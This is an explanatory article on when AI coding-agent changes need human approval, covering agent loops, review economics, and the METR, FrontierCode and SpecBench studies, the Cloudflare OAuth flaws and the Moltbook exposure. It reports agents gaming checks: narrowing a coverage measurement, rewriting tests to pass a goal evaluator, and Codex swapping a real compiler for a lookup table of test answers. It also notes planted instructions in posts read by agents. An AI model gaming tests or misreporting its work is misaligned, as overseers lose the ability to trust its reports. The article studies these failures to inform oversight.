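# Which AI agent changes still need human approval: architecture, authentication, payments and production deployment

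## Why some changes are kept for human approval

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task a person has set. Over many steps, it reads and edits files, runs commands and calls other services. Its work usually reaches users in two stages. First, the agent submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and someone accepts, or merges, it. The team then deploys the merged code to production, the live system and data that users depend on. A person can check the work at either stage, both or neither.

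Agents do best on tasks where a machine can check whether the work is done, for example by running a set of tests. Practitioners have drawn from this a rule of thumb that agents may run unattended on such tasks, while a person stays in charge of architecture (how the parts of a system fit together), authentication (how a system establishes who a user is), payments, production deployment, and any task without a clear end. The rule is recent, and most people who state it do so in a line or two. It also combines two separate worries, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear how an agent works unattended.

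### How an agent loop works

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until it meets a stop condition, the test for when to end.

In each cycle, the agent acts, for instance by editing a function that counts the days between two dates, and then the function's tests run. If a test fails, perhaps because 29 February still gives the wrong answer, the agent receives the failure message and edits the function again. Once every test passes, the stop condition is met and the loop ends. Because an agent can also repeat the same failed repair for hours, *Designing Loops*, a guide from the software company Software Mansion, calls for a hard cap on turns, time or money in every unattended loop.

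The best-known early loop is "Ralph", after Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. The engineer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduced it to one line of shell script:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line feeds a file of instructions to the agent and restarts it with the same file each time it exits. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates Huntley's post to July 2025. The agent starts each pass with no memory, so the state of the work has to be stored in files, namely a specification and a to-do list that the agent keeps up to date. Huntley instructed the agent to pick the most important item, check that the feature wasn't already in the code, write it, run the tests for that part, and save the change if they passed. Tests, type checkers and security scanners provide what he calls back pressure, which is anything that can automatically reject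 bad code.

In this pure form, Ralph has no stop condition, so Huntley supplied one himself. He watched the output for bad habits, threw away the to-do list when the work drifted, and on some mornings had to decide whether to rescue or discard a code base that no longer compiled. He also found that the agent tended to write minimal placeholder code, which he blamed on training that rewards code for compiling. He was building a new programming language from scratch, so losing a night's work did little harm. In an existing code base, he wrote, there was "no way in heck" he would use the technique.

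Later versions added the missing stopping condition. Matt Pocock's *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum* recommends a script that limits the number of passes and ends early if the agent prints an agreed completion phrase. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, intercepts the agent's attempt to exit and feeds the prompt back in until the phrase appears or the pass limit is reached.

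With a completion phrase, the agent that did the work also declares it finished. Pocock once set a loop to raise test coverage (the share of code that tests run) on a command-line tool of his. After three passes, the agent reported that it had covered all user-facing commands. But it had decided that commands labeled "internal" in the code were not user-facing and had excluded them from the coverage measurement, although Pocock used them himself and wanted them tested.

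Claude Code added the built-in commands /loop in March 2026 and /goal in May 2026, according to the newsletter Build to Launch. The /loop command reruns a prompt at an interval, such as every five minutes, and suits tasks that depend on changes outside the session, like watching a pull request for review comments. The /goal command keeps the agent working until a different model determines that a specified finish condition is met.

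### What the checker behind a goal command examines

Anthropic's documentation for /goal describes the check in detail. A developer might set the condition "all tests in test/auth pass", one of Anthropic's own examples. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. That model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- Not yet met: the agent goes back to work and takes the reason as guidance.
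- Met: the goal ends, and the transcript records it as achieved.
- Impossible: the goal ends, and the transcript records a failure.

The evaluator works only from what has already appeared in the conversation and does not run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises developers to write conditions that the agent's output can show have been met, such as a test command finishing without error.

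An agent can therefore meet the condition without doing good work. For example, if it cannot repair a failing login test, it might rewrite the test so that the transcript shows a clean run. Anthropic's remedy is to add constraints, such as forbidding changes to any other test file, but these only prevent problems the developer has thought of. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) explains in *Practical Loop Engineering* that the evaluator compares the transcript with the stated rules and does not judge whether the content is good. He has a second agent review the first one's drafts, but even then "done" remains "a claim and not a proof", as he wrote earlier in *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026).

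OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a goal command that lets the working model itself mark a goal complete, but only after comparing the objective with concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and logs, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*. This evidence includes more than a transcript, but the model still checks only what the developer asked for. For example, one of OpenAI's sample goals is to bring a checkout service's response time below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests keep passing. A checkout error that those tests miss would not stop the model from marking the goal complete. OpenAI advises against goals with a vague finish line, such as "Make this better".

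### The rule and its origin

The rule took its present form in June 2026, during an argument over how far to trust loops that prompt AI agents. On 7 June the developer Peter Steinberger told programmers to stop prompting agents themselves and to design loops that do it. Osmani took up the idea in an essay the same day and quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying his job was now to write loops.

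AlphaSignal, a newsletter for developers, answered within the month with *Most Developers Do Not Need Agent Loops Yet* (2026). The article set four conditions for a worthwhile loop: the task repeats, verification is automatic, the budget can absorb wasted attempts, and the agent has the tools a senior engineer would use. It also listed "bad first loops": architecture rewrites, authentication or payments code, production deploys, vague product work, and anything where "done" is a judgment call. This is the earliest traceable statement of the full list. The article draws heavily on Osmani's essay, but the list is not in that essay, and Anthropic's guide of 30 June has no equivalent.

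AlphaSignal offered its list as advice to people building their first loop and gave no separate reason for each entry. The advice soon became stricter. Lev Deviatkin's *Loop engineering* credited AlphaSignal with the four conditions, repeated the list under the heading that such work needs "a human in the chair", and added that anything irreversible needs a person's approval beforehand. Both articles also describe the "Ralph Wiggum loop" as a name for agents that declare success too early, but Huntley's post gives that name to the technique itself, so neither article is a careful guide to where these ideas came from.

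Parts of the rule may well be older. Kilo's *Ralph Wiggum*, an undated guide from a maker of coding tools, reserves architectural decisions and security-sensitive code for people. Pocock also supervises early architectural decisions, because the resulting code stays and any shortcut spreads through the project.

Deviatkin's list could mean that agents may not work on login code unattended, or only that their changes may not take effect without human approval. His own sample loop fits only the second reading, because it scans the authentication code every thirty minutes, proposes fixes and opens a draft pull request. AlphaSignal's checklist also supports that reading, since it includes human review before any merge, deployment or dependency change. Under this reading, an agent may draft a new login page overnight, and a person decides in the morning whether to merge it.

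Osmani's August essay is more useful than the lists in one respect, because he describes his own practice. He uses five to ten agents a day and hands them safer work, such as documenting a finished feature or checking that it has enough tests. He watches closely when a task gives the agent access to a system or touches authentication, security or finance, or when he suspects that even a good specification won't produce the right result. On his open-source repository, which at one point drew 80 to 90 pull requests a day, he lets a scheduled agent close contributions that break a written rule, such as the rule against translations. Closing one by mistake does little harm, since anyone can reopen it.

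His own near miss involved product features, not logins or money. He asked an agent to study competing products and draft changes that would fill the gaps. He read the research but not the code, and almost published changes that would have made the product more complicated for little gain. This is one engineer's account, with no measured comparison, but it shows a task going wrong because nobody could write a test for whether a change was worth having. A mistake in this project would have been embarrassing but fixable.

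### Two reasons in one rule

The near miss illustrates one of two reasons for the rule, which is that no available automatic check can settle whether the work is good. The other is that failure would be very harmful or irreversible. That depends on the blast radius, which is how much harm a bad change does, and on whether a rollback, which returns the system to its earlier state, would undo the harm. Kilo's guide separates the two reasons better than most. It says that architectural decisions need judgment, whereas authentication, payments and cryptography need human review "regardless of test results".

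The four kinds of change sit differently on these two axes. A formatting fix is included for comparison.

| Change | Can an automatic check settle it? | What can a failure cost? | Does rollback undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting fix | Yes, with a formatting tool | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Architecture | No, the evidence arrives over months | A great deal, slowly, as later work becomes harder | Early on; less so as other code comes to rely on it |
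| Authentication | In part, for the attacks someone thought to test | Strangers enter accounts | Not for data they have already copied |
| Payments | In part, if the specification is right | Money goes to the wrong place or in the wrong amount | Not for money that has left |
| Production deployment | Largely after the fact, from errors and complaints | Anything from nothing to the whole service | Usually for code; for deleted data, only with a backup |

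Architecture is on the list mainly because nobody can check it automatically. Software Mansion's guide sorts common tasks by what can verify them, and it lists "humans over time" as the verifier for architecture changes. In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes that, in his experience, models working in a loop respond to a local failure with a local defence, where a better design would make the failure impossible. Each of these changes would pass a test suite, but as they accumulate, the system looks sturdier while people understand it less and less.

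Some of the missing information is not in the code. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* argues that people have context about a product's users and setting that the AI system lacks, and that a person has to supply it as long as this is true. The argument weakens as a team writes more of that context down.

Tests can check much of the behaviour of authentication and payment code, but they can still miss mistakes. Tests can confirm that the right password opens an account and a wrong one does not, yet still pass if the password-reset link never expires. A test can confirm that a 20% discount on $50 leaves $40 to pay, but it won't detect that the system charges the customer twice when the browser repeats a request. Programmers make mistakes like these in all kinds of code, but logins and payments need human approval because a stranger may have read private messages, or money may have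 gone, before anyone fixes the mistake.

Architecture, authentication and payments are kinds of code, while production deployment is a step that even a formatting fix goes through. Approval is often required at this step because it is when mistakes start to affect users. But a person who must approve every deployment will spend most of that effort on changes that could hardly hurt anyone. To avoid this, a team has to look at what each deployment contains and what it can affect.

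### In, on and out of the loop

"Keeping a person in charge" can mean several things. "Human in the loop" means a person must approve a change or action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means a person sets the limits, watches and can intervene, but does not approve each step. "Human out of the loop" means a person says what the software should do and accepts or rejects the result as a user would, without looking at how the agent built it.

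In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026) of the consultancy Thoughtworks argues for the middle position. When people dislike a result, those in the loop correct the code, while those on the loop correct the instructions and checks that produced it so that the next result is better. Morris also worries that people who insist on reading every line become a bottleneck, because agents write code faster than people can inspect it.

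That is a good argument for work that a team can correct afterwards, but a weaker one where harm is immediate. A person watching can interrupt a slow drift in code quality, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Similarly, Osmani's "watching closely" protects a login change only if he also reads the code before it goes live, as he says he does with tasks he keeps an eye on.

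Approval takes two forms. In code review, a person reads a proposed change before it is merged into the shared code. The proposed code stays the same during the review, the reviewer can take an hour to read it, and it doesn't affect users in the meantime. In action approval, a person allows or refuses an action the agent requests to take now, such as running a command or sending data to another service. The agent waits for the answer, and the person sees the command but may not see its consequences.

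According to Anthropic's documentation, setting a goal in Claude Code removes the need for a new prompt after each turn but does not change the agent's permissions. In manual mode, Claude Code still asks before any action that the settings do not already allow. Auto mode removes those requests. With a goal set and auto mode on, an agent can work overnight without human input. If its only output is a pull request, code review can still stop a bad change. But if the agent also has a password to the production database, reviewing the pull request comes too late to stop anything it does there directly. Changes to architecture, authentication and payment code therefore mainly need code review, while deployments and operations on live data need approval before they run.

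### When a review pays for itself

Every approval costs something, so the practical question is whether it prevents more harm than it costs. A simple formula captures the comparison. Review pays when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the change is harmful, q the chance that the reviewer catches the harm, L the loss if the change goes through, and c the cost of the review and the delay. Without review the expected loss is p × L. With review it falls to p × (1 − q) × L, because the reviewer misses a share 1 − q of harmful changes, and the team pays c. The difference between the two is p × q × L − c.

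In this example with invented figures, a formatting fix and a change to the login code each have a 2% chance of being harmful. The reviewer catches half of all harmful changes, and a review costs $60 in working time and delay.

| | Formatting fix | Login change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if it goes through (L) | $200 | $500,000 |
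| Expected saving (p × q × L) | $2 | $5,000 |
| Cost of review (c) | $60 | $60 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

With these values, review breaks even at a loss of $6,000. In practice a formatting fix would also have a lower p, but the example holds p equal to show that the loss alone can decide whether review is worthwhile.

Of the two worries behind the rule, poor checks raise p and irreversible harm raises L. Because p and L are multiplied, an architecture change can deserve review even when L is moderate if there is no automated way to check whether it is sound, and a payment change can deserve it even when p is low.

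The cost c depends on how many other changes are waiting for review. AlphaSignal reports that Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic itself thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. When reviewers have a long queue, a $60 review of a formatting fix also delays the login change behind it. The value of q also falls as requests pile up. If it dropped to 0.5% in the example, the expected saving from reviewing the login change would be $50, which is less than the review costs.

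The formula is crude. It uses an average for L, but a company that one bad payment release could bankrupt has reason to pay for more review than the average would justify. It also assumes that p is known, but teams tend to judge p by whether the tests pass.

Weak tests raise p, which for a reviewer is the share of harmful changes among those that have already passed the tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents produce 1,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful, and that all 900 harmless ones pass. Strong tests stop 90 of the harmful changes, so 10 remain among 910, and p is about 1.1%. Weak tests stop only 30, so 70 remain among 970, and p is about 7.2%. Reviewing a login change is then worth about $18,000 instead of $2,700, while reviewing a formatting fix is still not worth $60. Test results can't distinguish the two sets of changes, because every change in both has passed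 every test.

An agent loop makes a passing result even less informative. The loop sends failed work back until it passes, and each failure message shows the agent what the test checks. The agent often uses the message to repair a real fault, but sometimes it satisfies the check and leaves the fault in place, as Pocock's agent did when it took the awkward commands out of the coverage count. Nearly all the work that comes out of the loop will have passed, so the pass rate barely helps a reviewer estimate p, which depends on the faults that the tests cannot detect.

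## Architecture changes that pass tests but that maintainers reject

Showing passing code to a project's maintainers can reveal what tests miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects (METR, 2026). An agent proposes a fix for each issue, and an automated grader accepts it if the right tests pass.

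### How maintainers judged passing code

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what a project merges, from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues. The grader had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the 31 it had rejected to check whether it was rejecting good work, and found that it had done so for only one of 27 issues.

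The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections and gave a main reason. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers also disagree with each other about human code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing changes. The grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. Without the adjustment,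 the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the passing changes.

The baseline also shows how noisy a single approval is. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes on a second review, even though these projects had already merged them. On average, they rated the human fixes about 90% of the way to mergeable. Much of the disagreement must therefore have been about finishing touches.

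METR sorted the rejections into three main kinds: changes that did not fix the issue or had bugs, changes that broke other code, and changes that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers accepted few more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

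These models are now more than a year old, and each had one attempt with no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The fixes were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, so the study is only indirect evidence about architecture. But it shows that maintainers' standards differ from what tests check, even for changes that involve little structure.

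### A benchmark for merging

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that judges code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed their criteria for merging a solution. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

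The score combines several checks. Tests examine the program's behaviour. The grading system also runs the agent's new tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the problem. Scope checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model grades the change for readability and project conventions, using the maintainer's written criteria.

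Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, set a higher standard than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements an agent should work out for itself. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed, and they fell most for the weaker models.

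| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead two weeks later with 49.1%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Extra computation helped only up to a point. At the maximum effort setting, the average cost rose to $44.70 per task, but the score was lower than at the setting below.

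A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the solutions clear every blocker, because failed solutions count as zero and no solution can score above 100%. If the successful solutions averaged 80%, for instance, about 61% would clear every blocker, and the other 39% would have a fault that a maintainer considers disqualifying. Cognition says that models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term consequences of their changes.

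### Parts that pass separately and fail together

In a larger program, poor structure can show up as wrong behaviour. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from scratch. These ranged from a reader for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version, to an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines. The agent received a specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification already required. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so the researchers measured how far the visible pass rate exceeded the hidden one.

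Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on which of three kinds of loop was driving it, including Huntley's Ralph technique. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some short programs also contained difficult interactions.

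In the database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and each piece passed its own visible test. But the pieces had no shared record of which columns existed. A hidden test might join employees to their departments and then group them by a department column, which the grouping code could not find. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The task has only 11 hidden tests, so the exact percentage is less informative than the cause of the failures.

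Deliberate cheating was rarer. In one run of a task to build a compiler for the C programming language, Codex fed the visible test programs to an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop replaced it with the lookup table, which scored higher on the visible tests.

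The agents in these experiments used models from early 2026 or before. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap. The database result is also somewhat encouraging because ordinary tests immediately exposed a design fault, the missing record of columns. The tests caught it because the specification said that users would combine the features, but no specification lists the changes that a team will want next year.

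### Costs that arrive after the merge

Lu and colleagues describe a small case of this problem. An agent had to create one function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function and had made this a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream, which is where the function currently sends its output. Users see the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

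Two designs can pass the same tests even though one is harder to change later. Suppose an online shop emails customers from 12 places in its code, for order confirmations, delivery notices and so on. In one design, each place calls the email provider directly. In the other, all 12 call a shared function, and only that function calls the provider. Both designs pass the tests, which check that each email reaches the right customer with the right text. Six months later, the shop decides to let customers choose text messages instead. Developers would have to add that choice in all 12 places in the first design, but could add it once, in the shared function, in the second.

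| | Direct calls | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at merge | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Time to build | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Places to edit for text messages | 12 | 1 |
| Time to edit them | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Total if the shop adds text messages | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| Total if it never does | 6 hours | 8 hours |

The shared function takes two extra hours to write now and saves 11 if the change comes. If r is the chance of that, the shared function is worth building when r × 11 > 2, or when r is above about 18%. Tests can't measure r, because it depends on the shop's plans and its customers. A manager who has just agreed to trial text messages knows more about it than anyone can learn from the code. If the shop will never need text messages, the direct calls are the better design, and a reviewer who insists on the shared function wastes two hours.

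Whoever makes the later change could also miss a place. If they have a 3% chance of overlooking any given one, the chance of missing at least one of the 12 is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Some customers who chose text messages would then keep getting emails. Pocock worried that later code copies early shortcuts, so there may be more than 12 places by then.

Coding agents weaken part of this argument. An agent might edit all 12 places in a few minutes, which leaves less reason to put effort into a design that avoids those edits. It could still miss a place, which is the kind of failure that FrontierCode 2.0's thoroughness criteria penalise. The strength of the case for good architecture therefore depends partly on how reliably future agents will find everything that needs changing, which is hard to know when merging.

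None of the three experiments measured these later effects. FrontierCode comes closest, but its criteria record only what maintainers expect to cause trouble. To measure the effects directly, someone would have to extend both designs months later and compare the hours spent and mistakes made.

### How much of the judgment software can take over

Once the shop has chosen the shared function, it can automate much of the supervision. The team can add a rule to the agent's instructions that all customer messages must go through that function. An automated structure check can reject any change in which another file loads the email provider's library. A reviewing agent can look for less obvious breaches, such as a second function that does the same job under a different name. Nobody then needs to read each new feature to check that it sends email properly.

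FrontierCode's maintainers turned much of their taste into tests, limits and written criteria, which is evidence that this can work. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by adding visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of conflicting demands. On several other tasks, it barely changed. They concluded that richer tests help an agent that can already do the work and lacks only the feedback.

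Models are also improving quickly. When FrontierCode first appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on its 50 hardest tasks. The Decoder reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5 the same month. The 49.1% for Fable 5.2 comes from a different set of tasks, so the three figures do not form a single trend, but models have clearly improved over those five months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Migrations are large-scale architectural work, but they are easier to check than new designs because engineers can usually compare the new system's behaviour with the old one's.

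Human review is also an imperfect standard for judging the software. An agent auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0 found a security vulnerability in a project's own code. Cognition's staff confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers.

People still have to choose the rule that these methods enforce. A structure check can keep all messages in one function, but it cannot show that emails and text messages belong together. The FrontierCode maintainers could spend 40 hours writing criteria for a task in a project they knew well, usually with an earlier solution to work from. A team considering a new design has no earlier solution to guide it. It can write down facts about its business for a reviewing agent to use, but someone still has to notice which facts matter.

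Rules can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests may reject valid solutions, because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change. Similarly, a structure check could block a better design because it breaks an outdated rule. If the agent can edit the check, it can bypass it whether or not the new design is better. Changes to the rules therefore need a person's approval, even when changes that follow the rules do not.

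### Reviewing the plan or the finished code

A person can make this judgment before the agent writes any code. Suppose the plan for the database gives joining, grouping and filtering separate code and mentions nothing they share. An engineer who knows databases could spot the gap in a few minutes and fix it by adding a paragraph to the plan. The researchers' own version of that database is about 30,000 lines long. Reading a program of that size would take 100 hours at an assumed 300 lines an hour, and repairing the fault might mean rewriting most of it.

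Reviewing a plan takes little effort (a low c in the earlier formula) and has a good chance q of catching a structural fault. Reading a very long change takes far more effort, and q probably falls as the reader tires.

But a good plan does not guarantee good code. "Add a warning function and use it everywhere" describes both versions of the `LOG_WARNING` change, which differ only in the code. An agent could also propose a proper compiler and deliver a lookup table. Osmani's near miss was of this kind, because he read his agent's research but not the resulting code.

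A reviewer who reads only the test results can also miss defects. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under what they describe as continuous human supervision. It passed the full suite of more than 900 test programs that had guided its development, and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The development suite contained only valid programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisor had any warning of the problem.

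When a change sets the structure of a system, a person should approve the plan and then read the parts of the code that will be hard to change later, mainly the functions that other code will call, the format of stored data and the rules about which parts may depend on which. In the shop, the reviewer would read the shared function and search for any remaining direct calls to the email provider, which might take ten minutes. Tests and reviewing agents can check the wording of each email, because a mistake there is easy to correct. A 17-line fix that stays within the existing structure doesn't need a separate plan review.

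No experiment here compared plan review with code review, and METR's maintainers saw only finished changes. This division of work between the two reviews is therefore inferred from where each failure would first have been visible. It also assumes that the agent keeps to the plan. If the agent finds partway through that the approved design won't work, it should stop and propose a new one, because nobody has reviewed what it would improvise.

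## Authentication code with and without human review

Published standards set out many of the requests a login system must refuse, so its reviewer has more to go on than an architecture reviewer, who has to guess what a team will want next year. In 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a login library that Claude had largely written and the company's engineers had checked. Early in 2026, security researchers found that anyone could read and change the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder had written none of its code. Both projects had security flaws, but Cloudflare's put users at risk only under particular conditions, while Moltbook's exposed every account.

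### How OAuth works

Cloudflare's library implements OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without learning the password. Suppose a photo-printing shop wants to fetch a customer's pictures from a photo-storage service:

1. The shop registers with the photo service in advance and lists the web addresses to which the service may send customers back.
2. The customer clicks "import my photos". The shop sends the customer's browser to the photo service, along with the shop's ID and one of those return addresses.
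3. The photo service asks the customer to log in and agree.
4. The photo service sends the browser back to the return address with a short-lived code.
5. The shop exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents whenever it fetches a picture.

The library does the photo service's share of this work. It keeps the list of registered shops, issues codes and tokens, and checks them when the shops send them back. Developers who use the library write the page that asks the customer for consent.

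### What Cloudflare's review caught

Cloudflare states in the library's README that Claude largely wrote the code and that security experts compared every line with the relevant standards. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of the platform the library runs on, wrote there that he had started the project expecting to laugh at terrible code. The code was better than he expected, and he had Claude fix most of the faults he found.

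The public commit history, a record of every saved change, includes many of Varda's prompts and shows some of those faults. The library encrypts the data attached to each permission, such as a username, so that a thief who copies the database can't read it without a valid token. In an early version, Claude stored a spare copy of the encryption key in the same database record. Varda pointed out that this defeated the encryption and told Claude to remove the copy.

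Another fault was harder to see. The library stores a hash of each token instead of the token itself. The hash is a string computed from the token, and the token cannot feasibly be recovered from it. Claude used the same hash to lock the encryption key, so the database held both the locked key and the string that unlocked it. Varda asked for a different calculation. Claude then proposed a deliberately slow one, which suits guessable passwords, and Varda replaced it with a fast one because tokens are long and random.

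With either fault, customers could still have logged in and applications could still have read their data, so an ordinary test of those features would have passed.

Claude saved time even with the review, by Varda's estimate. In a comment republished on the programmer Simon Willison's site (Willison, 2025), Varda said the work took a few days with AI and would have taken a few weeks or even months by hand. The commenter srhtftw objected that the commits ran from 27 February to 20 March 2025, and Varda replied that he had done a large amount of work on about five of those days. Nobody built the library by hand for comparison. Varda also called the project an ideal case, with a well-known standard, a well-known platform and a clear specification. He generally hadn't found that AI saved much time on the platform's own code.

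### What the review missed

Cloudflare disclosed two flaws in the library in spring 2025. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail* describes a missing check on the return address. An OAuth service should confirm that the address is registered before it sends a code there and again when someone exchanges the code for a token, but the library checked only at the exchange.

In the photo example, an attacker could make a link that contains the shop's ID but the attacker's own return address. A customer who has used the shop before visits a malicious page, which opens the link. If the photo service automatically approves shops that the customer has already approved, it sends the code to the attacker without asking anyone. The attacker could then impersonate the customer. The attack works only with automatic approval. The library leaves that feature to each application, but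 many applications have it. Cloudflare rated the flaw as medium severity, 6.0 out of 10.

This is one of the best-known mistakes in OAuth, and the standard covers it at length. The library's author added a note to the entry saying that "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He wrote that he had thought about the requirement a lot while designing the library, then forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

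The other flaw, CVE-2025-4144, involved an extra protection called PKCE. When the shop starts a request, it makes up a secret and sends the photo service a scrambled version. It must present the original secret to exchange the code later, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. According to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, the library included this check, but an attacker could make the library skip it. Cloudflare fixed the problem in version 0.0.5.

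Neil Madden, a security engineer who had worked on OAuth at the identity-software company ForgeRock, looked briefly at Cloudflare's OAuth library in June 2025. He found the code fairly well structured but wouldn't yet have recommended using it. His main complaint was that the tests covered only basic functions. He expected at least one test for every "MUST" and "MUST NOT" in the standard, the words that mark binding requirements. *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, a discussion that the user itsadok opened that month, includes passages from his assessment.

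He also found that the code generating token IDs favoured some characters. It took a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and reduced it to one of 62 characters. Since 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters came up 5 times in 256 and the other 54 came up 4 times. This loses only about 0.005 of 5.95 bits of randomness per character, and Madden did not think an attacker could exploit it. But the bug is a well-known one and had been there since the first commit. He took it as evidence that experts had either not read every line or trusted Claude too much.

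The commit history gave him another reason for doubt. On the first day, one developer saved 21 changes directly to the main version, with no sign of a code review. This does not disprove Cloudflare's account, since Varda was reading Claude's output as he went and colleagues may have read the code later or elsewhere. But no public evidence supports the claim that every line was reviewed, which Cloudflare still made in its README in March 2026.

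Some of the questionable choices came from the engineers rather than Claude. According to the commit log, they decided to let almost any website call the library from a visitor's browser. Approval also adds little when the reviewer relies on the agent to know what is correct. In another case, the engineers seem to have asked Claude how to support a certain kind of application and accepted its suggestion, a method that the newer version of OAuth had dropped.

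### The open database at Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its creator, whom SecurityBrief Asia identifies as Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code". He said he had a vision for the technical architecture, which AI then built. He didn't say whether he had read any of the code.

*Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company Wiz browsed Moltbook as an ordinary visitor would and, within minutes, found a way into its whole production database. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and the website's code included a Supabase key that every visitor's browser received. This is normal, because the key only identifies the project. Row Level Security protects the data through database rules that control which rows each user may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules in force, so anyone with the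 public key had full access.

Wiz tested this by requesting a few agents' names and secret keys without logging in. With the rules in place, the database would have returned an empty list or an error. It returned the keys. The exposed data included:

- 1.5 million keys, each of which gave full control of an agent's account
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing working passwords to other services, such as OpenAI keys

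Visitors could also edit any post on the site. Since thousands of agents read those posts, an attacker could have planted instructions for them to follow.

The repair took several rounds over just under three hours. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Moltbook first closed the tables of agents and owners, then the private messages, but Wiz found that it could still change public posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found three more open tables, and the last fix came at 01:00. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but the fixes could not recover any data that others might have copied earlier.

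### Why a working login can still be insecure

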